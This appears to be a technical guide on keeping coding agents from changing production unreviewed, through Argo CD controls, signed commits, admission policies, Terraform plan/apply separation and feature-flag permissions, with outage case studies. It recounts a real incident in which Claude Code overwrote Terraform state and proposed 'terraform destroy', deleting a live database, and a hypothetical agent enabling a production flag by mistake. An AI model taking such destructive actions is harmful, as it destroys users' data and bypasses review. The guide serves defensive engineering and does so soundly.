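A sync window is a period when Argo CD allows or blocks syncs. According to Argo CD's *Sync Windows*, a blocking window overrides an allowing one, and if no window matches an Application, Argo CD allows every sync. The shop could use windows to limit deployments to working hours, when someone would notice a problem. But when the window opens, automatic sync deploys whatever is on the tracked branch, even if no one has looked at it.

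Windows are more useful for making manual sync hard to undo, because they are set in the project and not in the Application, where a merged manifest could turn automatic sync back on. This window blocks automatic syncs all day but lets people start a sync by hand:

```yaml
syncWindows:
  - kind: deny
    schedule: "0 0 * * *"
    duration: 24h
    applications:
      - "shop-production"
    manualSync: true
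```

Cybozu's *SyncWindow*, the documentation for a tool that manages shared clusters, notes that permission to edit a project is essentially administrator privilege. The agent therefore shouldn't have that permission. While the sync window is in place, switching the Application to automatic sync would have no effect. The window also stops Argo CD from correcting drift, because self-healing is a kind of automatic sync.

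Argo CD treats a sync that a program requests through the API as manual, so the shop also has to limit who can request one. This rule gives the permission to release managers, for one Application only:

```
p, role:release-manager, applications, sync, shop/shop-production, allow
```

The "update" and "override" permissions need the same care. Someone who can update an Application can point it at a different branch. Someone with both "override" and "sync" can deploy manifests from their own machine without a commit, so an agent using that person's login wouldn't need the configuration repository. The shop can leave "override" out of the role.

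### Signed commits

Both controllers can refuse commits that don't carry a trusted signature. A signature shows that whoever made the commit had a particular key. Argo CD's *Git GnuPG signature verification* dates the first version of this check to release 1.7, although InfoQ presents it as new to Argo CD. Version 3.5 replaces the original check with a more flexible system called source integrity, in which an administrator sets a policy for each repository. If a check fails, Argo CD won't sync the Application.

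A policy has three modes. "None" checks nothing. "Head" checks only the commit or tag that Argo CD is about to deploy, so earlier unsigned commits can be deployed along with a signed one. Red Hat's issue tracker listed this as a weakness of the older system. "Strict" also checks earlier commits. Repositories with a long unsigned history would fail this check, so Argo CD lets a trusted person vouch for all previous commits by adding a signed "seal" commit, and checks back only as far as that seal.

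Argo CD's signature check has gaps that an administrator could easily miss. It doesn't verify a repository that no policy matches, so a typo in a policy's repository address turns the check off without blocking anything. The check also covers only Git, not templates or configuration that Argo CD fetches from other kinds of store. Flux can verify signed configuration in a container registry, which a team using "Gitless GitOps" would need.

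A valid signature doesn't mean anyone reviewed the change. If a local agent can use the developer's signing key, its commits carry the developer's signature. An image updater that commits directly needs a trusted key of its own, and anyone who takes that key can sign any change.

Argo CD's sample list of trusted keys includes the one GitHub uses to sign commits made through its website. A team that merges pull requests on the website has to trust that key, even though GitHub uses it for every account. The signature check therefore wouldn't show who approved a merge, though it would still catch an unsigned commit pushed with a leaked deploy key.

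To make a signature represent one person's approval, the shop could have Argo CD deploy only from tags that a release manager signs with a hardware key. Argo CD checks the tag's own signature, and an agent running commands can't physically touch the key. An agent could still create an unsigned tag, but Argo CD would refuse to deploy it.

### Admission policies

Everything described so far depends on Git or on the controller. Kubernetes can also check each request to create, change or delete an object before carrying it out, using rules called admission policies. They apply equally to Argo CD, an engineer's terminal and an agent that has found a cluster login. The web shop could use them to require that:

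- every image comes from the shop's own registry and is named by digest;
- every image has an attestation showing that the expected workflow built it from main;
- no program runs with administrator rights on the underlying machine;
- nobody deletes the volume that holds customer orders without a separate emergency login.

The attestation rule would stop the updater from deploying an image built on the agent's branch. Kubernetes' built-in policy language can't look up attestations, so the shop would need an add-on such as Kyverno or Sigstore's policy controller. The shop also has to decide what happens when the add-on is down. If Kubernetes rejects every request, the outage could prevent an urgent repair, and if it accepts them, images that break the rule can be deployed unnoticed.

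Admission policies check an object's fields, so they can't detect a wrong voucher calculation. Because the policies are also objects in the cluster, a controller with administrator rights would delete one if a merged manifest required it, unless the project or a restricted account prevents this. The policies therefore belong in a repository that only administrators can change.

### Keeping agents away from the controller itself

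An agent might need access to Argo CD, for example to find out why the voucher fix failed to deploy. Someone at the shop might provide it through an MCP server, which holds an Argo CD token and gives the agent tools such as "show status" and "sync". If the token belongs to a release manager and one of the tools can start a sync, the agent can deploy without a person's approval, even if the shop has taken away its terminal and cluster login.

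Leaving out the sync tool helps only if the agent can't read the token and call Argo CD's API directly. The server should therefore run on a separate machine from the agent, with a token that permits only what the tools are meant to do.

Even read-only tokens have sometimes exposed credentials. On 4 September 2025, the Argo CD project disclosed a flaw that let tokens with permission to read a project's details also retrieve the usernames and passwords for its repositories. MITRE's official record, *Argo CD* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 10, the maximum. Versions 2.13.9, 2.14.16, 3.0.14 and 3.1.2 fix it.

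Red Hat's *CVE-2025-55190* rates the same flaw only "Important", on the grounds that an attacker would first need a login or a stolen token, and could then tamper only with the projects associated with that token. But an agent with an Argo CD tool server may already have a suitable token. The harm then depends on the exposed credential. A credential that can only read the configuration repository lets the agent see what the manifests contain, while one shared with an image updater may let it commit to the tracked branch. A team that ran an affected version should replace its repository credentials as well as upgrade, because upgrading doesn't invalidate credentials that someone has already copied.

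A second flaw, from May 2026, let someone with read-only access to Argo CD obtain secrets stored in the cluster. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42880* (2026), in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 and lists 3.2.11 and 3.3.9 as the fixed versions. Both flaws are fixed, but they are a reason not to assume that read-only access is harmless when deciding what to connect to an agent.

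The controller also needs protection from other programs on its network. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62185* (2026) reported that Argo CD's Helm chart, a common installation package, set up no network restrictions by default before version 10.0.0, so any program in the cluster could contact Argo CD's internal services. Through a related flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15416* rates 8.9, a program with that access could take control of the whole cluster without logging in. Many organisations run their self-hosted runners on Kubernetes. If the shop ran the agent's test jobs in the production cluster, unreviewed code would already be inside that network, so those jobs should run in a different cluster. The shop should also install the network restrictions and turn on the certificate checks between Argo CD's components, which version 3.5 offers but leaves off by default.

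For most debugging, the agent doesn't need to contact Argo CD. A small job that the production team controls can post each deployment's status and error message to the pull request, where the agent can read them without an Argo CD token. Error messages and logs may contain customers' data or text that a stranger wrote, so the job should post only the fields that developers need.

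## Separating plan from apply for infrastructure

Premise 6 is that no other route alters production. The web shop's deployment gate, or its GitOps controller, determines which version of the program runs. But the shop's infrastructure files describe the database the program depends on, and a change to them could delete every customer's orders without changing the program. Infrastructure tools can work out what a change would do before making it, so an organisation can let an agent propose changes without letting it apply them.

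### Files, state, plan and apply

With infrastructure-as-code, a team describes its cloud resources in text files, and a program creates the resources from those files. The web shop uses HashiCorp's Terraform. One entry in the shop's infrastructure directory describes the order database, and others describe the network around it.

The files alone don't identify which real database an entry refers to, so Terraform keeps a separate record, called the state, that links each entry to a resource at the cloud provider. Terraform plans to create a resource for any entry that has no match in the state, and to delete any resource in the state that no entry describes.

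Terraform's plan step compares the configuration files, the saved state and the real resources, and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. The apply step makes those changes.

### A rename that deletes a database

Suppose the agent, while fixing the voucher bug, sees that the database's entry is called "main" and renames it "orders" for clarity. In the pull request, this is one changed word. An abridged plan looks like this:

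```
  # aws_db_instance.main will be destroyed
  # (because aws_db_instance.main is not in configuration)
  - resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
      - identifier          = "shop-orders" -> null
      - deletion_protection = false -> null
    }

  # aws_db_instance.orders will be created
  + resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      + identifier          = "shop-orders"
      + deletion_protection = false
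    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform matches entries to resources by the entry's name, so it treats the rename as a request to delete one database and create another, which would be empty.

A reviewer should first read the last line of the plan, which counts the resources to be destroyed, because a tidy-up shouldn't destroy anything. The reviewer should then check what kind of resource is at stake, since Terraform can recreate a firewall rule in seconds but not three years of orders. The matching identifiers only mean that the new, empty database would have the old one's name, though they may make the change look harmless.

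The agent can keep the new name safely by adding a "moved" block, which tells Terraform that both names refer to the same resource:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.main
  to   = aws_db_instance.orders
}
```

The plan then reports a move and nothing to destroy.

### From the agent's edit to the apply

HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes a cycle in which Terraform produces a plan, a person reviews it, and Terraform applies it. For the web shop, the cycle would work as follows:

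1. The agent edits the infrastructure files on its own branch and opens a pull request. It has no cloud credentials.
2. After a person reviews and merges the change, a job on main computes a plan and saves it to a file. The job's cloud role can read resources but can't change them.
3. Someone on the production team reads the plan.
4. A second job, with a role that can make changes, applies the saved file.

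The main commands in the shop's GitHub workflow would be:

```yaml
jobs:
  plan:
    steps:
      - run: terraform init -input=false
      - run: terraform plan -input=false -out=tfplan
  apply:
    needs: plan
    environment: production
    steps:
      - run: terraform apply -input=false tfplan
```

The second job waits for a reviewer because it refers to the production environment, and the write role's trust policy accepts only jobs from that environment. The sample leaves out the steps that give each job its role and carry the plan between machines. HashiCorp recommends copying the whole working directory to the same path on the second machine, which needs the same operating system and Terraform plug-in versions. It also warns that Terraform can't detect whether the two roles belong to the same cloud account, so an administrator has to check that.

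### Saved plans and stale plans

A saved plan contains a full copy of the configuration, the state and the variables that Terraform used. It also contains Terraform's final decisions, so nobody can add options when applying it. The plan is therefore well suited to approval, and it records the files involved more reliably than the agents' lists that Hossen tested.

If the apply job doesn't pass the saved plan file, Terraform computes a new plan. An engineer running Terraform interactively would see that plan and have to confirm it. In a pipeline nobody can answer the prompt, so teams often add `-auto-approve`, and Terraform then carries out a plan that nobody has seen. Suppose the production team approves a plan to add a cache server, and someone then deletes a network rule by hand. The new plan would also restore that rule, a change the team never approved.

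According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation because it treats passing the file as approval. A person therefore has to approve the plan outside Terraform, in this case through GitHub's production environment.

A saved plan lists the steps from one particular state to another, so it becomes stale when the state changes. If the shop has two plans waiting and applies one, the other no longer starts from the current state. HashiCorp recommends having only one plan outstanding at a time. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* explains that its hosted service, HCP Terraform, discards a saved plan if the state has changed, so a stale plan can't be applied by mistake. The service may also discard a plan that nobody confirms within a few weeks.

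Having to recompute and review a stale plan is annoying, but the old approval was for a change to infrastructure that has since changed. Terraform can still fail to detect that a saved plan is out of date, because a change made by hand at the cloud provider doesn't alter Terraform's state. It is best to allow production changes outside the Terraform workflow only in an emergency, and to compute a new plan afterwards.

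The plan file needs protection because the state and variables in it may include passwords. On GitHub, anyone with read access to a repository, including the agent, can download the files its jobs save. The shop should encrypt the plan or keep it in storage that only the plan and apply jobs can reach.

### Applying before or after the merge

Atlantis, an open-source server that runs Terraform for pull requests, normally applies a change before anyone merges it. It computes a plan when someone opens a pull request and applies that plan file when someone comments "atlantis apply". Teams like this order because they can fix a failed apply in the same pull request, before the broken code reaches main.

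Atlantis doesn't require approval by default. Atlantis' *Command Requirements* lists three conditions an administrator can add: "approved" requires approval from someone other than the author, "mergeable" requires that the platform would allow a merge, and "undiverged" requires that the main branch hasn't changed since the plan. Once a pull request meets the conditions, anyone who can comment on it can start the apply. An agent with write access can comment, so whoever gives the last required approval should assume the apply may follow at once.

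On GitHub, Atlantis's "approved" requirement accepts an approval from anyone who can read the repository. In a bug report for Atlantis 0.27.2, a user describes a pull request that needed a code owner's approval. Someone else approved it, Atlantis applied it, and GitHub then refused the merge, so production had changed to match code that wasn't on main. The suggested remedy was "mergeable", which makes Atlantis follow GitHub's branch rules, including those on code owners. Without a protected branch, though, GitHub treats every pull request as mergeable unless it has a conflict. GitLab's *Atlantis Setup Guide for Infrastructure Deployments* requires both "approved" and "mergeable" for the company's own infrastructure.

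An administrator should set these conditions on the Atlantis server and not let repositories override them. Atlantis reads a repository's settings file from the pull request's branch, so an agent could otherwise remove the conditions in the same change they are meant to restrict.

HCP Terraform applies changes after the merge. According to HashiCorp's *UI and VCS-driven run workflow*, a pull request gets a speculative plan, which nobody can apply. Merging starts a new run with a new plan, and by default that run waits until someone with permission clicks "Confirm & Apply". The plans can differ because the first uses the files on the agent's branch and the state at that moment. If other changes reach main in the meantime, only the second plan reflects them, so the person who confirms has to read the second one.

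HCP Terraform keeps the permission to apply separate from write access on GitHub. HashiCorp's *Workspace permissions* describes a Plan role that can start plans but not apply them, and a Write role that can do both. An agent that can merge on GitHub therefore can't confirm a run unless it also has an HCP Terraform login with permission to apply. But HCP Terraform doesn't link its accounts to GitHub accounts, so it can't check whether the person who confirms a change also wrote it or asked for it.

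An administrator can remove this separation by turning on auto-apply, which applies a successful plan immediately after the merge. If an agent then merges a change that no person has inspected, the change can go straight to live infrastructure.

| | Atlantis | HCP Terraform linked to GitHub | The web shop's own workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the apply happens | Before the merge | After the merge | After the merge |
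| Which plan Terraform applies | The one on the pull request | A new one from after the merge | The saved one from after the merge |
| Who can trigger the apply | Anyone who can comment, once the conditions are met | Anyone with apply permission or, with auto-apply, whoever merges | A reviewer of the production environment |
| If nobody changes the defaults | A comment is enough | The run waits for confirmation | The job doesn't wait, because a new environment has no reviewers |

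Some tools allow an apply either before or after the merge. Terrateam's *Apply Requirements and Overrides* describes a setting, off by default, that allows an apply only after the merge.

A green check on the pull request is poor evidence that the plan ran or that the apply succeeded. HCP Terraform posts a passing status even when it skips a plan because it classifies the changed files as irrelevant, and it doesn't update the status if the apply later fails.

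### Planning can run code and read secrets

An agent that edits Terraform files can cause code to run as soon as the plan job starts, before anyone has read the change. To compare the files with the real resources, Terraform runs providers, the plug-ins that communicate with each cloud service, and the configuration can name which providers to use. Some kinds of entry can also run a program during the plan. People often treat planning as harmless because it doesn't change any infrastructure, but that assumes the configuration contains nothing malicious.

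HashiCorp's *Security model* states that, for security purposes, permission to plan is equivalent to permission to write. In HCP Terraform, both plan and apply can read all of a workspace's variables and its state. Marking a variable as sensitive hides it on the website but not from code that runs during the plan. The Plan role is meant to prevent accidents and won't stop someone who is trying to get the secrets.

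HCP Terraform doesn't automatically plan pull requests from forks, because a plan can run malicious code. An agent with write access opens its pull requests from inside the repository, so HCP Terraform plans them automatically. The Atlantis documentation warns that requiring approval for the apply isn't enough if someone might submit a malicious plan. Atlantis usually runs on a server with credentials for the infrastructure, so code that runs during a plan may be able to reach the credentials for the apply.

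A read-only role prevents the planning job from using its own cloud access to delete the database, but the job can still read the database's password in the state. Anyone with that password and a network connection to the database can change the orders directly.

The two vendors' advice, taken together, suggests several precautions for the web shop:

- Turn off automatic plans on pull requests from people or agents it doesn't trust, or require an approval before the plan as well as before the apply.
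- Install approved providers in advance, and block the planning machine's access to the rest of the internet.
- Use temporary credentials. HCP Terraform can use one cloud role for planning and another for applying.
- Keep passwords out of the state, for instance by using Terraform's ephemeral values, which it doesn't save to the state or to plan files.

The drawback is that a reviewer may have to judge the pull request without a production plan. The shop could let the agent plan freely against a staging account with no real data. A plan there would still have shown that the rename destroys a database.

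### Refusing a plan that deletes a database

A tired reviewer may miss one deletion in a plan of 80 changes, but a program won't. Terraform can export a saved plan in a structured form that lists the actions for each resource. This rule, for the policy checker Conftest, rejects any plan that would delete a database or a storage bucket:

```rego
package main

protected := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_s3_bucket"}

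deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type in protected
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

A rule that blocks deletions would stop the rename and also any replacement, which Terraform lists as a deletion and a creation. The rule has to be kept where the agent can't edit it, and a person on the production team needs a way to approve a deliberate deletion.

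HCP Terraform checks policies between plan and apply. A failed mandatory policy stops the run, while a failed advisory policy only produces a warning. In its August 2026 guidance on AI agents, HashiCorp claims that an agent can't bypass a mandatory policy unless it has permission to manage or override policies. However, its security documentation describes policies as guardrails, "not a security boundary". That description is safer to plan around because a policy checks the changes in the plan, and the plan doesn't list what any scripts in the configuration would do during the apply. A policy can reliably catch a mistaken rename, but only a narrow write role limits what a script can do.

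Deletion protection is the last barrier. Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting makes it reject a plan to destroy a resource. But the setting is part of the resource's entry, so removing the entry also removes the setting. The rename removes the "main" entry, so the setting there wouldn't have saved the database.

The cloud provider's deletion protection would have prevented the deletion. With it on, AWS rejects any request to delete the database, whichever user or tool sends it. Someone can still turn the protection off first, and if Terraform manages the setting, an agent could propose that change in an earlier pull request. A reviewer should treat a plan line that changes "deletion_protection" from true to false as seriously as the deletion itself. The shop can also deny the write role permission to delete databases and reserve that permission for a separate emergency role.

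### The DataTalks.Club loss

On 26 February 2026, a coding agent used Terraform to delete the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published an account of the loss. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he covers Terraform in his own curriculum, so he wasn't new to the tool.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping the two separate. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When he let Claude run plan and then apply, Terraform found no state and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the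 apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes every resource listed in the state, saying this would be cleaner than deleting resources one by one. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

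The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the machines that ran the platform. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Its automated snapshots were gone too, but AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file did cause the duplicates, but on Grigorev's account, the arrival of the old state file made the destroy command so damaging. With the state from that evening, the command would have deleted only what Terraform had just created.

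Almost every step of the workflow above was missing. Claude had credentials that could change production, so there was no separate write role. The state file was on a laptop, where the agent could overwrite it. Nobody saved and read a plan for the destroy command, which would have named the database. No policy blocked the deletion, and deletion protection was off. Grigorev was at the keyboard throughout and had spotted the first bad plan, but his presence wasn't enough without a list of deletions to read. He blames himself for treating plan, apply and destroy as work he could delegate, which "removed the last safety layer".

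The evidence here is mainly one man's account of his own mistake, and the AI Incident Database's entry also draws on his post. He had little reason to make himself look worse, and his account is detailed enough to check each step against how Terraform works.

Grigorev has since moved the state to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that the backup works. Claude no longer runs any Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs every destructive command himself, which suits one person with one platform but would be slow for a large company.

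### What to let an agent do with Terraform

An agent that can't run a plan can't check its own work, so many teams will want to give it some access. Scalr, which sells a Terraform management service, recommends giving the agent read-only cloud credentials that are just sufficient for a plan, and denying it apply, destroy and state writes. The ban on state writes matters because at DataTalks.Club the agent did the damage by replacing the state and then running an ordinary command.

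HashiCorp offers an MCP server that connects agents to HCP Terraform. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference*, the tools that apply a run, approve it automatically or destroy infrastructure are off by default and controlled by the setting `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS`. With the setting off, the agent can still start runs that plan and then wait for approval. If the workspace has auto-apply on and the agent's token has permission to apply, such a run might apply without waiting. The tools that edit variables, update workspaces and grant teams access also stay on. The agent's token limits what it can do with these tools, so the token should have the Plan role at most, and only in a workspace whose secrets the agent is allowed to see.

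The vendors differ on whose permissions an agent should have. HashiCorp recommends a separate identity limited to one project. InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Neo, the agent from HashiCorp's competitor Pulumi, works within the permissions of the user who started it and opens pull requests for human review. If that user can change production, the review is the main safeguard against Neo doing so, as a second person's approval should have been for Kiro at AWS. A separate identity without permission to apply is safer, because the agent still can't apply changes when someone skips the review.

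## Feature flags and runtime configuration

The web shop can also change what customers see without deploying an image or applying a Terraform plan. Its redesigned checkout page has been in production for weeks behind a feature flag, and customers will see it as soon as someone turns the flag on. For premise 6, the flag is another route to production, and the deployment gate doesn't cover it.

### How a flag works

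In the program, a flag is an ordinary condition:

```python
if flags.is_enabled("new-checkout", customer, default=False):
    return new_checkout(cart)
return old_checkout(cart)
```

The image contains the code for both pages but not the flag's value. The value usually comes from a flag service, a separate system where people set a rule for each flag, such as "on for staff" or "on for 10% of customers". A library inside the shop's program downloads the rules, keeps them in memory and picks up changes, often within seconds. After someone edits the rule, the next customer to check out may get the new page.

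None of this produces a deployment event. The image digest stays the same and no workflow starts, so GitHub has no job to hold. The configuration repository hasn't changed either, so Argo CD still reports the shop as in sync.

The agent can influence the flag from the repository only through the default value in the code, which the program uses if it can't get a rule from the flag service. If the agent changed that default to "True", an outage at the flag service could release the new page. Reviewers should check the default and any code the pull request changes outside the condition, because that code runs whether the flag is on or off.

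Flags are one kind of runtime configuration, which is any value that running software reads and people can change without installing a new version. The shop has others:

- Remote configuration, such as the largest discount a voucher may give.
- Routing rules, which determine which servers receive customers' requests. If a new version is already running but idle, sending customers to it releases it.
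- Rule files, such as the list of patterns that a fraud filter loads. A program often generates these files, so nobody reads them.
- Settings that an engineer edits in a web console, such as how long a login lasts.

paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, observes that the fastest of these controls are usually outside the code pipeline, where more people can use them with less review.

### Which approval covered the new checkout page

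Suppose the agent builds the new checkout page, and events go as follows:

1. On 2 March, the agent opens a pull request with the page behind the flag. A colleague reviews and merges it.
2. A release manager approves the deployment. The flag is off in production, so customers will see no difference, and the release manager doesn't try the page.
3. Over the next three weeks, the agent adds saved cards and gift vouchers to the page. The release manager approves four more deployments for the same reason.
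4. On 24 March, a tester reports that the page doesn't appear in staging. The developer asks the agent to fix this. The agent now has a tool that can change flags, and it turns the flag on in production by mistake.

The code reviews covered the text of the page, and the deployment approvals covered installing five images with the flag off. Everyone followed the rules, but no approval covered letting customers use the page, and in step 4 the agent reached production by itself.

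Hossen's question about what an approval binds applies here too. The deployment approval binds only the image, but what customers get also depends on the value of every flag the image reads. Testing every combination isn't realistic, since 20 on-off flags have about a million combinations. The shop should instead have someone approve turning on the flag as a separate decision, specific to this page, these customers and the version now running.

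A release manager who had tried the page with the flag on could fairly claim to have approved that version for release, but not the saved cards, which in this example were added later.

### Outages that began with a configuration change

Several companies have published post-mortems of large outages that began with a configuration change. They show that such a change can leave little time to notice a mistake.

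On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud's APIs began returning errors around the world. Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to a check that Google had deployed on 29 May in Service Control, the system that authorises API requests. Google rolled the check out region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. Two weeks later, someone inserted a policy change with blank fields. It reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

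This resembles the checkout example because dormant code passed through a staged deployment and new data activated it later. Google promised to roll out such data gradually and to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. It believes a flag would have exposed the bug in staging, which is plausible if someone had turned the flag on there and used a policy with blank fields.

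On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had what it called its worst outage since 2019. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to a database's permissions made a query return duplicate rows. A program ran that query every five minutes to generate a file for detecting bots. The duplicates doubled the file's size, which exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic and caused that software to crash. Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, but each bad file went to every machine on the network at once.

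The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal by 17:06. Cloudflare later gave the duration as about 2 hours and 10 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with that timeline. It promised to check files it generates as carefully as files from users, and to add more global kill switches, which turn a feature off everywhere.

On 5 December, using an existing kill switch caused another outage. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability when they found that an internal testing tool didn't support it. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they followed the standard procedure and turned it off through the global configuration system. Nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the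 code for years. The change spread across the network within a minute. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

New versions of Cloudflare's software had to pass several gates, starting with employees' traffic, but configuration changes skipped them. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare calls this "a serious gap" and promises to send configuration through the same gates.

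In a later case, on 28 September 2026, Google removed an unused flag from the remote configuration of its Firebase analytics library for Apple devices. Mourits and Kahn (2026), in *Google Analytics for Firebase iOS SDK outage on September 28, 2026*, explain that the two-line change left the library with a reference to the missing flag, so the library crashed apps when it fetched the new configuration. Google served the faulty configuration for 2 hours and 11 minutes. Gangwar (2026), in *Thousands of iOS apps started crashing because of Google (wait, what?)*, reports that some apps crashed over 5,000 times more often than normal.

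Google uses these flags as kill switches, so it built the system to send changes everywhere at once. According to Firerun's *Firebase Postmortem Blames a Two-Line Cleanup for iOS Crashes* (2026), the change passed the existing tests, and Google promised to fix the library within a week. A team might well give an agent the tedious work of removing old flags, and a reviewer could easily assume a two-line deletion is harmless.

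Routing changes can do similar damage. Microsoft 365's email service failed worldwide on 12 November 2026 and was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that about 15 hours earlier, Teams, Microsoft's chat service, had switched back to a gateway that also served email. The extra traffic helped expose a defect that Microsoft had introduced in July. The routing change was only one of several causes. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that about 14% of server capacity was already offline and that barriers meant to contain a failure didn't work. Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how Teams responds when a gateway fails.

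None of these accounts attributes the outage to an AI agent, and Microsoft ruled AI out. That may not be true of every recent outage. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages from that November week and links to a report that bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) blamed AI-driven security patches. Hochstein found explicit evidence of security patching only in the NSA's case.

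The cases show that experienced engineers can cause a worldwide failure through a route that their deployment gates don't cover. An agent with the same permissions could too, but the cases don't show how likely it is to make such a change.

### Permissions, approvals and audit

The simplest way to protect the web shop is to deny the agent permission to change flags in production. Flag services commonly let an administrator set permissions separately for each environment, so the agent could create flags and switch them in staging but only read them in production. With these permissions, the flag service would have rejected the agent's mistaken request in the checkout example.

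When a person changes a production flag, the shop can require a second person to approve the change. As with deployments, the approver should be someone who doesn't direct agents and whose login no agent can use. An administrator should also test whether the rule applies to changes made through the API, because an agent is more likely to use the API than the website.

An approval rule for feature flags has to cover every edit that affects who gets a feature, not just the on-off switch. Suppose a flag turns on a new checkout page for three test accounts. Changing the flag's audience from "test accounts" to "everyone" releases the page, even though the flag was already on.

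An audit log records who changed a flag, when, and what the old value was, but it doesn't prevent the change. The log shortens an outage if engineers can see flag changes next to deployments, because otherwise they may search for a faulty deployment that never happened.

### Tokens and tool servers

A program that uses flags only needs to read them. LaunchDarkly, a commercial flag service, gives programs an SDK key for reading flags and requires a separate access token to change them through its API. The shop's program should hold only an SDK key, so that code an agent slips into the program can't use that key to turn on a flag.

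Tokens with write access to feature flags often end up in pipelines, for example because a job creates a flag for each new feature. Such a token should be limited to staging. If a job must change production flags, its token belongs in the protected environment with the other production credentials.

Flag vendors also offer MCP servers. LaunchDarkly's includes tools that create flags and change their settings. An agent that writes code behind a flag can use the server to create the flag, turn it on in staging and later find flags that nobody uses. If its token can write to production, the agent can also release its own code.

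Organisations often grant this power through the tool server without deciding to. An engineer may set up the server so that the agent can look up which flags exist, and use their own token because it is at hand. A confirmation prompt on the agent's own machine isn't enough, so the token should allow only what the agent's work requires, as with Argo CD's tool server.

### Flags kept in Git

The shop could also keep its flag values in a file in the configuration repository. Turning on the new checkout page would then take a pull request and an approval from the production team, and the GitOps controller would apply it:

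```yaml
flags:
  new-checkout: false
  gift-vouchers: true
```

Keeping feature flags in a file that the GitOps controller syncs puts them behind a gate the organization already maintains, and the controller can correct changes that someone makes directly on the cluster. An approver can also see the flag's value next to the image's digest. The file has to be in the configuration repository, because an agent that could merge to the application repository might otherwise turn on its own feature in the same pull request that added it.

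Keeping flags in Git slows changes to them, because someone has to approve the commit and then the change waits for Argo CD's next check. Rules such as "on for 10% of customers in Norway" are also awkward to maintain in a file, which is one reason companies pay for flag services.

### Staged rollout of configuration

A staged rollout sends a configuration change to a small group first and spreads it only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone for this after its two outages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually while monitoring network health, and reverses it automatically if there is a problem. Teams can use it for a data file like the one behind the November outage or a control flag like the one in December. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes this way and claims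 that a repeat of the November change would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

The web shop could do the same on a smaller scale by turning on the new checkout page for 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and stopping if errors rise. This also limits the damage from an unapproved change, provided the agent can't skip the stages or edit the thresholds.

Staging is a limited safeguard, and the rollout continues without approval if the measurements look normal. The measurements detect crashes better than wrong results, so a checkout page that applies vouchers twice might pass every stage. Staging also misses faults that appear only in situations the stages don't include. paddo describes an October 2025 outage of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for routing web traffic, that lasted eight and a half hours. Microsoft had staged rollout and a saved good configuration, but two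 versions of its control system had together produced settings that caused the failure, and its tests didn't cover that combination.

### Switching off freely, switching on with approval

Flags are also the fastest way to withdraw a bad change. If the new checkout page starts charging customers twice, turning off its flag takes seconds, while a new deployment would need a build, a review and a rollout. Requiring approval for every flag change would slow the withdrawal when delay does the most harm. In Cloudflare's December outage, a 10-minute wait for approval would have extended the outage from 25 minutes to 35.

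Cloudflare's experience supports this objection. In both of its 2025 outages, its access controls kept engineers from the tools they needed and slowed the repair. Cloudflare has since added backup ways to authorise people for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. An organisation that restricts access to its flags because of agents could slow its on-call engineers in the same way.

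One compromise is to require approval to turn a flag on but not to turn it off. This works for the new checkout page, because with the flag off, customers see the page they have used for years. It works less well for several other kinds of flag.

Turning some flags off is dangerous. If the shop's fraud check has a flag, turning it off lets stolen cards through. Google Cloud (2025) reports a broadly similar incident on 19 May 2025, when a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag in its virtual machine service and caused problems for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

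The old behaviour may also have stopped working. Suppose the new checkout page has been on for three months, and someone has removed a database column that only the old page used. Turning the flag off would then send every customer to a broken page. Even an established kill switch can fail the first time someone uses it in a new way, as happened in Cloudflare's December outage.

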